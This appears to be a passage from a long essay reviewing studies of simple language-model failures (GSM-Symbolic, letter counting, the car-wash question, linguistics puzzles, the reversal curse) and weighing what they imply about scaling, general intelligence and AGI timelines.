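In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) studied a different weakness. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version, but many models did somewhat worse on the new ones than on the originals.

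A second dataset, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause to each problem that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Compared with the original GSM8K, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview and by about 65 points for the model with the largest drop.

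GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 95.2 to 94.9 percent when the names and numbers changed, so the plain variations are poor evidence against strong models. But success on one kind of problem doesn't guarantee success on another. Nezhurina and colleagues found much larger swings in GPT-4o's performance on the question about Alice's brother, so that result deserves more weight.

The irrelevant clauses markedly lowered the score of even a reasoning model, but textbook problems rarely mention a number that the student doesn't need. A student who has learned this might subtract the small kiwis too, so a comparison with people would help to interpret the scores.

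Two studies from 2026 suggest that the effect now depends on what the extra words contain. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added harmless descriptions to practical questions, for example that a couch had a light gray fabric cover. The descriptions contained nothing the models could use in a calculation, and accuracy across ten models changed by between −2.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

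Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, asked 12 models to work out the details of impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The questions were full of irrelevant numbers, and the more a question contained, the less often the models objected to the plan. But each basic scenario kept the same numbers in every rewrite, so the comparison is between different scenarios, and those with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons. Adding and removing numbers in the same question would be a better test.

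### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

For a long time, many language models miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", usually answering two instead of three. A child who can read and count can get this right, but a model doesn't receive the word as a row of letters.

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a code number for each piece. To count the *r*s, it must have learned from other text that the first piece contains one, the second none and the third two, and it must then add these numbers. If the user types the word with spaces between the letters, each letter usually becomes a separate token and the task becomes ordinary counting.

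A person who has heard a word but never seen it written may also miscount its letters without being bad at counting. The strawberry question therefore reveals more about how text enters the model than about how well the model reasons. A model that read single characters could answer it correctly and still reason poorly.

Malek and colleagues made the task longer by asking models to count how many times a single character appeared in a paragraph. They also asked how many times one word appeared. The table shows results for paragraphs of at least 50 words. Models had five attempts at each task and passed if any attempt was right.

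| Model | Counting one word | Counting one character |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 5% |

The contrast fits the tokenization explanation, since whole words are easier to find in a sequence of tokens. But a common letter occurs many more times in a paragraph than most words, which gives the model more chances to lose count. Even o1 scored below 40 percent when it had to count three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. Errors accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

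In August 2025, Malek and colleagues described the strawberry failure as a problem of the recent past. o1 also counted characters in whole paragraphs, so it can't have succeeded only by memorizing the answer for "strawberry".

### Whether to drive to the car wash

In February 2026, a new question spread on social media. It begins "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and asks whether to walk or drive. The user should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post whose author had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent.

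Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the first large count, came from a company that sells access to AI models. On a single attempt, 11 models gave the right answer, "drive", but only five did so in all ten attempts of a second test. Those five were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten attempts and GPT-5.2 in none. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5 percent chose "drive", so the answer is less obvious to hurried readers than it seems.

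A model can also give the right answer with the wrong explanation. On the first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later attempts, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

Reasoning settings seem to matter, but the evidence is informal. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, tested models in ordinary chat interfaces, with the car wash 100 feet away. With thinking off, GPT 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong reply, word for word. With thinking on, all but 5.4 answered correctly. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in every mode, including extended thinking.

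Each of these results comes from a single attempt. The author reports that DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, and attributes the change to an update. But a model that is right half the time would fail and then pass in one out of four such pairs of attempts without any update. Wunderlich tested models repeatedly and found that many vary this much.

#### Testing whether the car matters

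Li and colleagues point out that more attempts at the same question can't show whether a model answers "drive" because it accounts for the need to have the car there or because it tends to recommend driving in general. So they also asked questions in which walking is the right choice, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

They first measured how strongly seven open models preferred one answer to the other. Their score is

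*s* = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model understood that the car had to be at the car wash, the distance should not affect its answer. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car only shifted the scores towards driving.

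For Qwen3-32B at 10 meters, *s* was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. Even at 4.9, walking was about 134 times as probable as driving. The model switched to driving only at 2 kilometers for the car wash and 5 kilometers for the coffee shop. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but its *s* was only 0.9 for the coffee shop at 10 meters, so a modest shift was enough to change its answer from walking to driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten attempts.

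These scores come from models that had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. For the main test, the researchers let ten models respond normally to 100 pairs of everyday questions. The questions in each pair differ by a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", which removes the need for a vehicle. Human raters had to agree that the edit reversed the correct choice, and the researchers finalized the questions before any model answered them.

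The table shows how often five of the models chose the more demanding option, such as driving. The first column covers 16 scenarios of the car-wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination.

| | Needed, car-wash type | Needed, all scenarios | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 99% | 12% |
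| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | – | 96% | 10% |

A perfect model would score 100 percent in the first two columns and 0 percent in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it chose the demanding option in 18 percent of the cases where nothing required it. A test with only car-wash questions would not have revealed this. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions.

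The difference between two columns, which Li and colleagues call selectivity, measures how far the condition affects the choice:

*S* = P(demanding option when needed) − P(demanding option when not needed)

Across all scenarios, *S* is 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.87 for the raters and 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout. A model that always recommends driving scores 0.

#### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

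*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured prompt called STAR made Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer "drive" in 100 out of 100 attempts. When the same structure was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The perfect score can't show whether STAR improved the model's reasoning or just made it favour driving, because there was no question where walking is correct.

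Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three general-purpose prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations clearly improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. Telling a model to think step by step made almost no difference. Li and colleagues kept the models' default reasoning settings, so the test doesn't show what effect a larger reasoning budget would have.

Wu and colleagues got much better results from prompts that told models to check whether a task was possible. But all their tasks were impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have received full marks. They also looked at cases where four models had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact on its own, more than 90 percent of the new answers were right. The models evidently had the knowledge, which is unsurprising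 since they had already mentioned the problem, but they did not reliably act on it.

### Linguistics problems in disguise

Changing the numbers in a school problem leaves most of the text unchanged, so a model may still benefit from having seen similar problems. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, disguises problems more thoroughly. It starts with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules. A model that already knows some of the language can answer without working them out.

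The researchers replaced letters and letter combinations throughout each problem while keeping the patterns that the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* when the word's last vowel is *e* or *i* and *-suz* when it is *o* or *u*, so *ev* ("house") becomes *evsiz* ("without a house"). If *o* replaces *e* and *u* replaces *i* everywhere, these words become *ov* and *ovsuz*. A solver can still work out the rule, which random vowel swaps would have destroyed, but knowing Turkish helps much less.

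The best models answered about 59 percent of the original questions correctly. On the disguised ones, GPT-5 had the top score of 48 percent, and it reached only about 31 percent on the hardest problems. More reasoning helped o3-mini, which scored 31 percent with high reasoning effort and 13 percent with low effort.

Two checks support the view that knowledge had inflated the original scores. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8 percent of the original questions correctly, but only 2 percent of the disguised ones. Disguising also lowered scores on problems from the 2025 competition, which the researchers tested before the problems were published. Models could not have memorized these problems, so at least part of the drop must have another cause, such as models being unable to use their knowledge of the languages.

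Unfamiliar spelling may also make a problem harder. In a trial with 172 people, those who received disguised problems did 5.7 percent worse. This suggests that lost knowledge doesn't explain all of the models' drop, but we can't simply subtract 5.7 percent from that drop, because the trial used only six problems, all relatively easy. The models also still solved some disguised problems, which is evidence that they can work out unfamiliar rules, though far from perfectly.

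### How people choose the examples

Failures with narrow causes have faded most. OpenAI's o1 could count letters, and changing the numbers in school problems hardly affected GPT-4o. In 2026, models again fell back on known answers and overlooked unstated conditions when given questions that were new to them. New examples are more informative than old ones because the old ones may have entered the training data, as the AIW problem perhaps did.

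People rarely find new examples of these failures by sampling questions at random. Suppose a model answers 98 percent of easy questions correctly. Someone who tries 200 of them will find about four failures. If they post only those four, the model will seem to fail every easy question. The failures are real, but readers can't tell from the posts how often they happen.

A large benchmark can have the same bias. Wu and colleagues tested their questions on a strong reasoning model, kept those it failed and rewrote those it solved to hide the trap better. They state that the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are in everyday use. The best score, 54.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, therefore doesn't measure how often that model overlooks the obvious in ordinary conversations.

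Scores on tests of unstated conditions can depend heavily on the choice of questions. In the two 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5 percent on Wu and colleagues' questions and 100 percent on Li and colleagues' questions where the condition applied. GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 and 92 percent. The answer format probably matters too, since Li and colleagues offered a choice of two actions, while Wu and colleagues required the model to reject the whole task.

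Li and colleagues also biased their questions by leaving out scenarios on which the human raters disagreed, so the remaining ones are clearer than many that people face in daily life. But they did not select questions because models had failed them, and GPT-5.4 still missed the need to bring the object in more than half of its answers to questions of the car-wash type.

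## What these failures imply about scaling and general intelligence

The best-known argument against scaling requires only one clear failure, so it depends less on how often models make simple mistakes, though that frequency matters a great deal to people who use them. In September 2023, soon after the reversal curse paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the result to a counterexample in mathematics. The claim that all odd numbers are prime holds for 3, 5 and 7, but 9 disproves it.

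The reversal curse refutes the claim that a model trained to predict text will learn every simple consequence of what it reads. But a model with this weakness might still become able to do most intellectual work, so sceptics need further premises to reach a conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of abilities that people have.

### The sceptics' case

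Marcus presented the reversal curse as a new case of a problem he had described in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. He had argued that multilayer neural networks can't freely generalize universal rules because they have no explicit variables. A variable is a placeholder, like *x* and *y* in the rule "if *x* is the mother of *y*, then *y* is a child of *x*". A program that contains this rule can apply it to any two people, including people who aren't in its data. A network that learns only from examples has no such rule, so on his account it does well on cases similar to its examples and badly on cases that are less similar.

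He had found something similar in 1998, when neural networks had great trouble generalizing identity. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. The output unit for the last digit has only ever had to produce 0, so the network may copy 1111 as 1110. What it learned about the other digits doesn't carry over to the last one, much as learning to name Daphne Barrington's film when given her name doesn't teach a model to name her when given the film.

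Marcus also linked the result to a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that thought is systematic, meaning that a mind that can understand *a* in relation to *b* can also understand *b* in relation to *a*. The reversal curse is a slightly different problem, however. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", but the second statement doesn't follow from the first. Language models can read and write both sentences, but they fail to recall a stored fact when asked for it in the reverse direction.

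In his essay, he asked how anyone could think AGI was close when models still had not learned to reverse a fact, even though the training text must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships. He concluded that the field needed new ideas, perhaps neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

In *Will scaling work?* (December 2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the dispute as a debate between two invented characters, Skeptic and Believer. Skeptic points out that a model trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input still can't identify Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. If that much text isn't enough, Skeptic argues, 2 billion years' worth may not be enough either, just as no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon. Skeptic objects mainly to how little a model learns from each text, whereas Marcus objected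 to the kind of system.

The researchers who found the failures drew narrower conclusions. Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse a failure of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Writers often state a fact in both orders, so where "A is B" appears, "B is A" is more likely to appear too. A good meta-learner would learn this pattern in pretraining and, after training on a new fact in one order, give a higher probability to the reverse. The models did not raise this probability. The researchers consider "a failure of logical deduction" a useful but too simple description, because training teaches a model to predict what people write rather than what is true. A model could in principle have inferred the reversed fact and still not produce it.

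Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that reasoning in large models is fragile, not absent. In one experiment, they added "Alice is female" to the question about Alice's brother, which already called her "she". The sentence added no information but raised average scores, especially those of Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The models that improved therefore probably had some ability to solve the problem, but not a firm grasp of it. The sentence may have helped by drawing attention to the step that models usually missed. Even with this hint, GPT-4o did much worse on two of the four variations than on the other two, which it almost always got right.

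### From simple failures to a claim about scaling

Put as a series of steps, the argument against scaling runs as follows:

1. Language models fail to make a very simple generalization.
2. Making the models larger doesn't remove the failure.
3. A generally intelligent system would not have the failure.
4. Therefore, making language models larger will not produce general intelligence.

A conclusion about general intelligence follows from these failures only if the experiments test abilities that general intelligence requires. The experiments show most clearly that models can't reverse a newly learned fact when they must answer immediately from memory. But most definitions of general intelligence concern what a system can achieve when it is allowed to take time, make notes and look things up.

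Several groups have found the failure by different methods, so it is real. Defenders of language models argue that it is a failure of recall, because a model can reverse the same fact when the fact is in its prompt. Marcus answered that reversing a fact in the prompt is mere template matching, and that users shouldn't have to ask in a special way when the model already has the information it needs to answer.

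That is a fair complaint about usefulness, but models' success at reversing facts given in the prompt counts against his explanation. If models had nothing that worked like a variable, they should fail just as badly on unfamiliar names in a prompt, and strong models don't. Wang and Sun's modified network could also reverse stored facts, without an explicit rule for doing so. The lack of symbolic rules is therefore probably not the cause of the failure, or at least adding them is not the only possible fix.

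Whether size helps depends on the failure. Reverse recall of newly fine-tuned facts stayed flat from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest. On the question about Alice's brother, larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. A sceptic can therefore cite only the first result as evidence that size doesn't help.

Patel's Believer responds even to the flat results, pointing out that neural networks sometimes show grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Believer expects a similar process to give larger models trained on more varied data better ways of learning. Skeptic replies that grokking takes far too many examples. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while training a model on a single copy of Copernicus produces no such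 immediate change.

Both have some support. Wang and Sun's ordinary models did learn to reverse facts, but only when each person was treated as a single unit. No experiment has shown the general ability emerging from ordinary text.

Learning to reverse facts also lowers a model's loss very little in ordinary training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sentence in 10,000 reverses a fact the model has seen in only one order, and that the ability to reverse facts would raise the probability of the right name from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3. The loss on that name would fall by ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. Averaged over all sentences, that is about 0.0009 nats per sentence, compared with a total loss of about 10 nats for the example sentence about Valentina Tereshkova. A model could therefore follow its scaling law closely for a long time without learning to reverse facts.

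### How people and monkeys recall pairs

People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so the claim that a generally intelligent system would not have the reversal curse should be checked against how people recall information. Berglund and colleagues point out that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and that many experiments have found backward recall harder. In one experiment they cite, changing how the material looked and where it appeared affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people use different mental processes for the two.

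Experiments with word pairs are a closer human comparison to the reversal curse than reciting a list backwards. In these experiments, a person studies pairs such as "lamp – river" and later has to give one word when shown the other. Naming the first woman in space similarly takes one step, from a description to a name. Reciting a list backwards is more demanding because a person has to produce a whole sequence in a new order.

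The psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that associations between paired words are symmetric, meaning that learning to go from the first word to the second creates an equally strong link back. People are often worse at recalling the first word from the second, but Asch and Ebenholtz attributed this to practice. During learning, people repeatedly produce the second word and only read the first, so the second comes to mind more easily. The difference largely disappears when both words are equally easy to recall.

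Something like this affects models too, since Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models favour names from the ends of training sentences. But it doesn't explain the reversal curse. In the latent learning experiment by Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, each invented thing was the answer to about 40 training facts on average, so the model had plenty of practice producing every name. It still failed on the missing reversals.

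Michael Kahana pointed out in 2002 that equal scores in both directions don't prove that a person has stored a single link, because two separate links could have the same average strength. If people recall 60 percent of pairs in each direction and the two links are independent, they should get both directions right for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of the pairs. With a single link, the figure should be close to 60 percent. Some pairs are easier than others, which would raise the 36 percent figure even with separate links, so the fair comparison is with people who take the same test twice in the same direction. Kahana found that success in one direction predicted success in the other very strongly, about as well as a repeated test would.

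Human memory therefore looks quite different from that of models trained with masking, which probably store the two directions of a fact as two entries. Researchers could check that finding with Kahana's method by training a model until it recalls about 60 percent of facts in each direction, then counting how often it gets both directions of the same fact right.

Monkeys are more like language models on this kind of test. In 1982, Murray Sidman and colleagues taught rhesus monkeys and baboons to choose one image after seeing another, such as a green patch after a horizontal line. The researchers then showed the second image and offered the first as a choice. The animals failed to reverse the pairs, while most of the children who took a similar test succeeded.

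Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues reported a related difference between people and macaques in a 2023 brain-imaging study. They showed both species pairs of stimuli in a fixed order, then presented some wrong pairs. Human brains showed signals of surprise at wrong pairs in either the original or the reverse order, while the monkeys' brains did so only in the original order. The researchers suggested that people may have a brain network for using symbols that monkeys lack.

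The animal results can support either side. Monkeys see, plan and learn well without automatically reversing what they have learned, so an animal can be quite intelligent without this ability. But monkeys are not generally intelligent in the sense that matters for the argument, and people, who are, do reverse what they learn in such tasks. The animal evidence therefore doesn't refute the claim that general intelligence requires this ability.

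Patel's Believer argues that chimpanzee thinking surely has weaknesses more embarrassing than the reversal curse, and that a brain three times as large "plus some finetuning" was enough to overcome them. Believer supports this with the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

The analogy shows that a simple failure in a small system needn't persist in a larger one. But it is weak evidence about the reversal curse, because larger GPT-3 models were no better at reverse recall. The human brain also differs from a chimpanzee's in more than size, and if van Kerkoerle and colleagues are right about a special network, the ability to reverse pairs may depend on one of those other differences.

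The comparison with monkeys is also limited because a monkey fails the test even though it has just seen the pairs, while a language model can reverse almost any fact in its prompt. Both seem to learn associations in one direction, but the model can also state the rule that connects a mother and her child.

Experiments on human memory have the opposite limitation, because a person who studies the pair "lamp–river" sees both words together and can rehearse them in either order before storing them. The closest equivalent for a model is to read a fact in its prompt, write down what follows from it, and then train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues used this method, and it greatly improved reverse recall. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from what people do with a fact before they store it.

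People's recall isn't perfectly symmetric outside the laboratory either. Language learners usually understand a foreign word well before they can reliably produce it from its translation. But they usually have some chance of producing it, and Berglund and colleagues write that they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models.

Marcus rejects the comparison with people. He wouldn't want a calculator to be slower and less accurate on awkward numbers just because people are, and he expects computers to make the best use of the information they have. This is a reasonable standard for software, but perfectly symmetric recall can't be a requirement for general intelligence if people fall short of it. Human memory supports at most a weaker requirement, that a general intelligence should have a fair chance of recalling a well-learned fact in either direction.

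### Four possible conclusions

Sceptics could draw conclusions of very different strength from the failures:

1. No model trained by next-token prediction can be generally intelligent.
2. Larger pretraining runs alone will not remove the failures.
3. Benchmark scores overstate how reliable models are.
4. Models need more data per fact than people do.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that autoregressive models can't be generally intelligent. Training on reversed text and masked fine-tuning both let these models recall facts in reverse, and a model with a search engine may not need to recall them at all. A sceptic could define general intelligence as the ability to read a fact once and use it in any direction from memory. Current models don't meet that definition, but the sceptic's argument would then depend mostly on the definition rather than the experiments.

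The claim that larger pretraining runs won't fix these failures has good support for the reversal curse, both from measurements that stayed flat as models grew and from the gradient and factorization explanations. A much larger model might still learn a general rule for reversing facts, and more text can hide the problem without removing it. The claim has much less support for the question about Alice's brother, where larger models did do better.

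The best supported of the four claims is that benchmark scores overstate reliability. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nezhurina and colleagues tested did very well on MATH-500 and scored 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it almost never solved the easy question about Alice's friends. A user who knew only the two benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect this failure.

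Science scores, however, seem to have given some indication of which models would handle the easy friends question, while mathematics scores gave little. Across the eight reasoning models in the comparison, the correlation with the score on the friends question is 0.62 for GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, 0.32 for the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 0.08 for MATH-500. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Eight models are too few for a firm estimate, and several share the same origin.

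The claim about data per fact is the most modest, but it is harder to test than the one about benchmarks. Patel's figure of 20,000 years measures total text, but a model also learns far more facts than any person. A person who has read for 20 years has used a thousandth as much text, so if the model has learned a thousand times as many facts, both have used the same amount of text per fact.

Berglund and colleagues gave their models 30 wordings of every fact, and in an earlier study a model combined facts from two documents only when it had seen at least ten paraphrases of each. People in word-pair experiments often learn a pair from one or a few presentations. These results are hard to compare, though, because people usually take the test soon afterwards, and meaningful sentences may be easier or harder to learn than random pairs. A proper comparison would give people and models the same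 new facts, test them after a delay, and count how many presentations each needs to answer in both directions.

The reversal curse at least shows where models need extra data, since they have to learn each order of a fact separately. Longer descriptions increase this need. If a biography contains six facts, someone could ask for the person's name using any of 63 (2⁶ − 1) combinations of them. Golovneva and colleagues' models, trained on reversed biographies, could name a person from all six facts but not from the birth date alone. The internet probably contains many of these combinations for a famous person, but it may contain only a single page about an obscure one.

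A need for more data is a barrier to scaling only if the data run out. Patel's Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times as much good text as exists. The estimate was rough even in 2023, and it assumes developers keep using the same methods.

### Whether later progress counts as scaling

Developers changed their methods, and models went on to solve much harder problems. The computer scientist Donald Knuth said he had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). But the same model failed most of the altered riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* when tested without extended reasoning.

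A defender of language models can conclude that the simple failures did not prevent the harder achievements. This is easy to explain in mathematics, where a model can write out its work and has most of the information it needs in the prompt. Reverse recall may matter more in research that starts from a need, such as a chemist's search for a substance with a certain property. If a model has only read the substance's name before its properties, it may fail to recall the name when given the properties. Search engines reduce this problem, but only if someone has described the substance in terms that match the search.

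Sceptics can point out that these successes did not come from larger pretraining runs alone. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that investors had spent around half a trillion dollars on the premise that scaling would lead to AGI, and that pure scaling had not done so. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, from December 2025, Marcus wrote that the field was starting to agree with him. He mentioned a keynote by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and reports that most companies had seen little return on generative AI. Researchers' opinions are relevant evidence, but companies' returns are weak evidence about whether scaling improves reasoning, because they also depend on how each company uses a model.

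Marcus's most specific claim is about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which combines a language model with ordinary software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he wrote that the tool's core is a large set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also counts AlphaFold, AlphaProof, several other systems and any language model that runs code to get an answer as neurosymbolic.

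The number of branch points doesn't show how much of the improvement they account for. An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing an older and a newer model, each with and without the surrounding software. If the older model with the software did as well as the newer one, that would support Marcus. If the newer model was far better in both conditions, the improvement would come mainly from the model. Even then, reinforcement learning and larger training runs might both have contributed to the newer model's advantage.

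Much of the dispute depends on how broadly each side defines its terms. If running a calculator makes a system neurosymbolic, almost every useful AI product is now neurosymbolic, and the success of these products can't show that scaling was unimportant. Almost any progress counts in favour of scaling, and no result could count against it, if the term includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and search.

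Patel wrote the debate in *Will scaling work?* before reasoning models appeared, but his Believer already defended more than larger pretraining runs. Believer predicted that reinforcement learning would start to work once models sometimes solved a hard problem by chance, since developers could then reward the one success in a hundred and gradually make such successes more common. Skeptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities.

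Believer was right that the method would greatly improve results on problems with checkable answers. Skeptic's doubt about underlying abilities is harder to settle. s1.1-32B succeeded on the questions about Alice after a small amount of further training, which suggests that training can bring out abilities a model already has. If so, pretraining had given the model more ability than the simple failures seemed to show.

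The slogan that scale is all you need has held up poorly if it means scaling pretraining alone. Believer's broader version, in which developers scale several methods and add new ones as they go, has held up much better. The reversal curse is evidence only against the narrow version, because models can get around it using methods that the broader version allows.

### Timelines

The two sides now disagree less about what systems can do than about what they still lack. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus called Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but wrote that it still makes plenty of mistakes and is obviously not AGI. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued at a software conference that year that pure language models will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques. His argument is about method and doesn't imply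 any particular date for AGI.

In 2023, Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that Skeptic was right. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) described himself as moderately pessimistic about the short term and extremely optimistic about the long term. He noted that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that this would make little sense if a system that learned like a person were close. His objection resembles the one about meta-learning, since in both cases developers have to train a model on something that a person could work out or pick up alone.

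Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from spring 2026, argues that AGI could arrive soon even if the sceptics are right about language models. The post uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance would be nine more years. One common version of the rule gives the chance that the advance comes within *t* years as

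P = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

where *a* is the number of years since the last one. With *a* = 9, the chance is 50 percent within nine years and 25 percent within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. The post adds that companies already have the computers to scale up a new method quickly, and that they would try the proposals already available if progress with language models stopped.

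Researchers reported in 2023 that a model trained to fill in blanks avoided much of the reversal curse, and Golovneva and colleagues published reverse training the following year. Because the weakness has several known remedies, it is a poor reason to expect a long delay, although developers may see little benefit in paying for them while search and written reasoning work well enough.

Lindy's Law is a weak basis for a forecast because the result depends heavily on which past advance one chooses. The post's list also includes the multilayer neural network, dated 1967. A sceptic who thinks the missing idea is as fundamental as the multilayer network would set *a* to 59, and the wait for a 25 percent chance would grow from three years to about 20. The formula also only estimates when an advance of a certain size will come, and the next one might not be the one that general intelligence needs.
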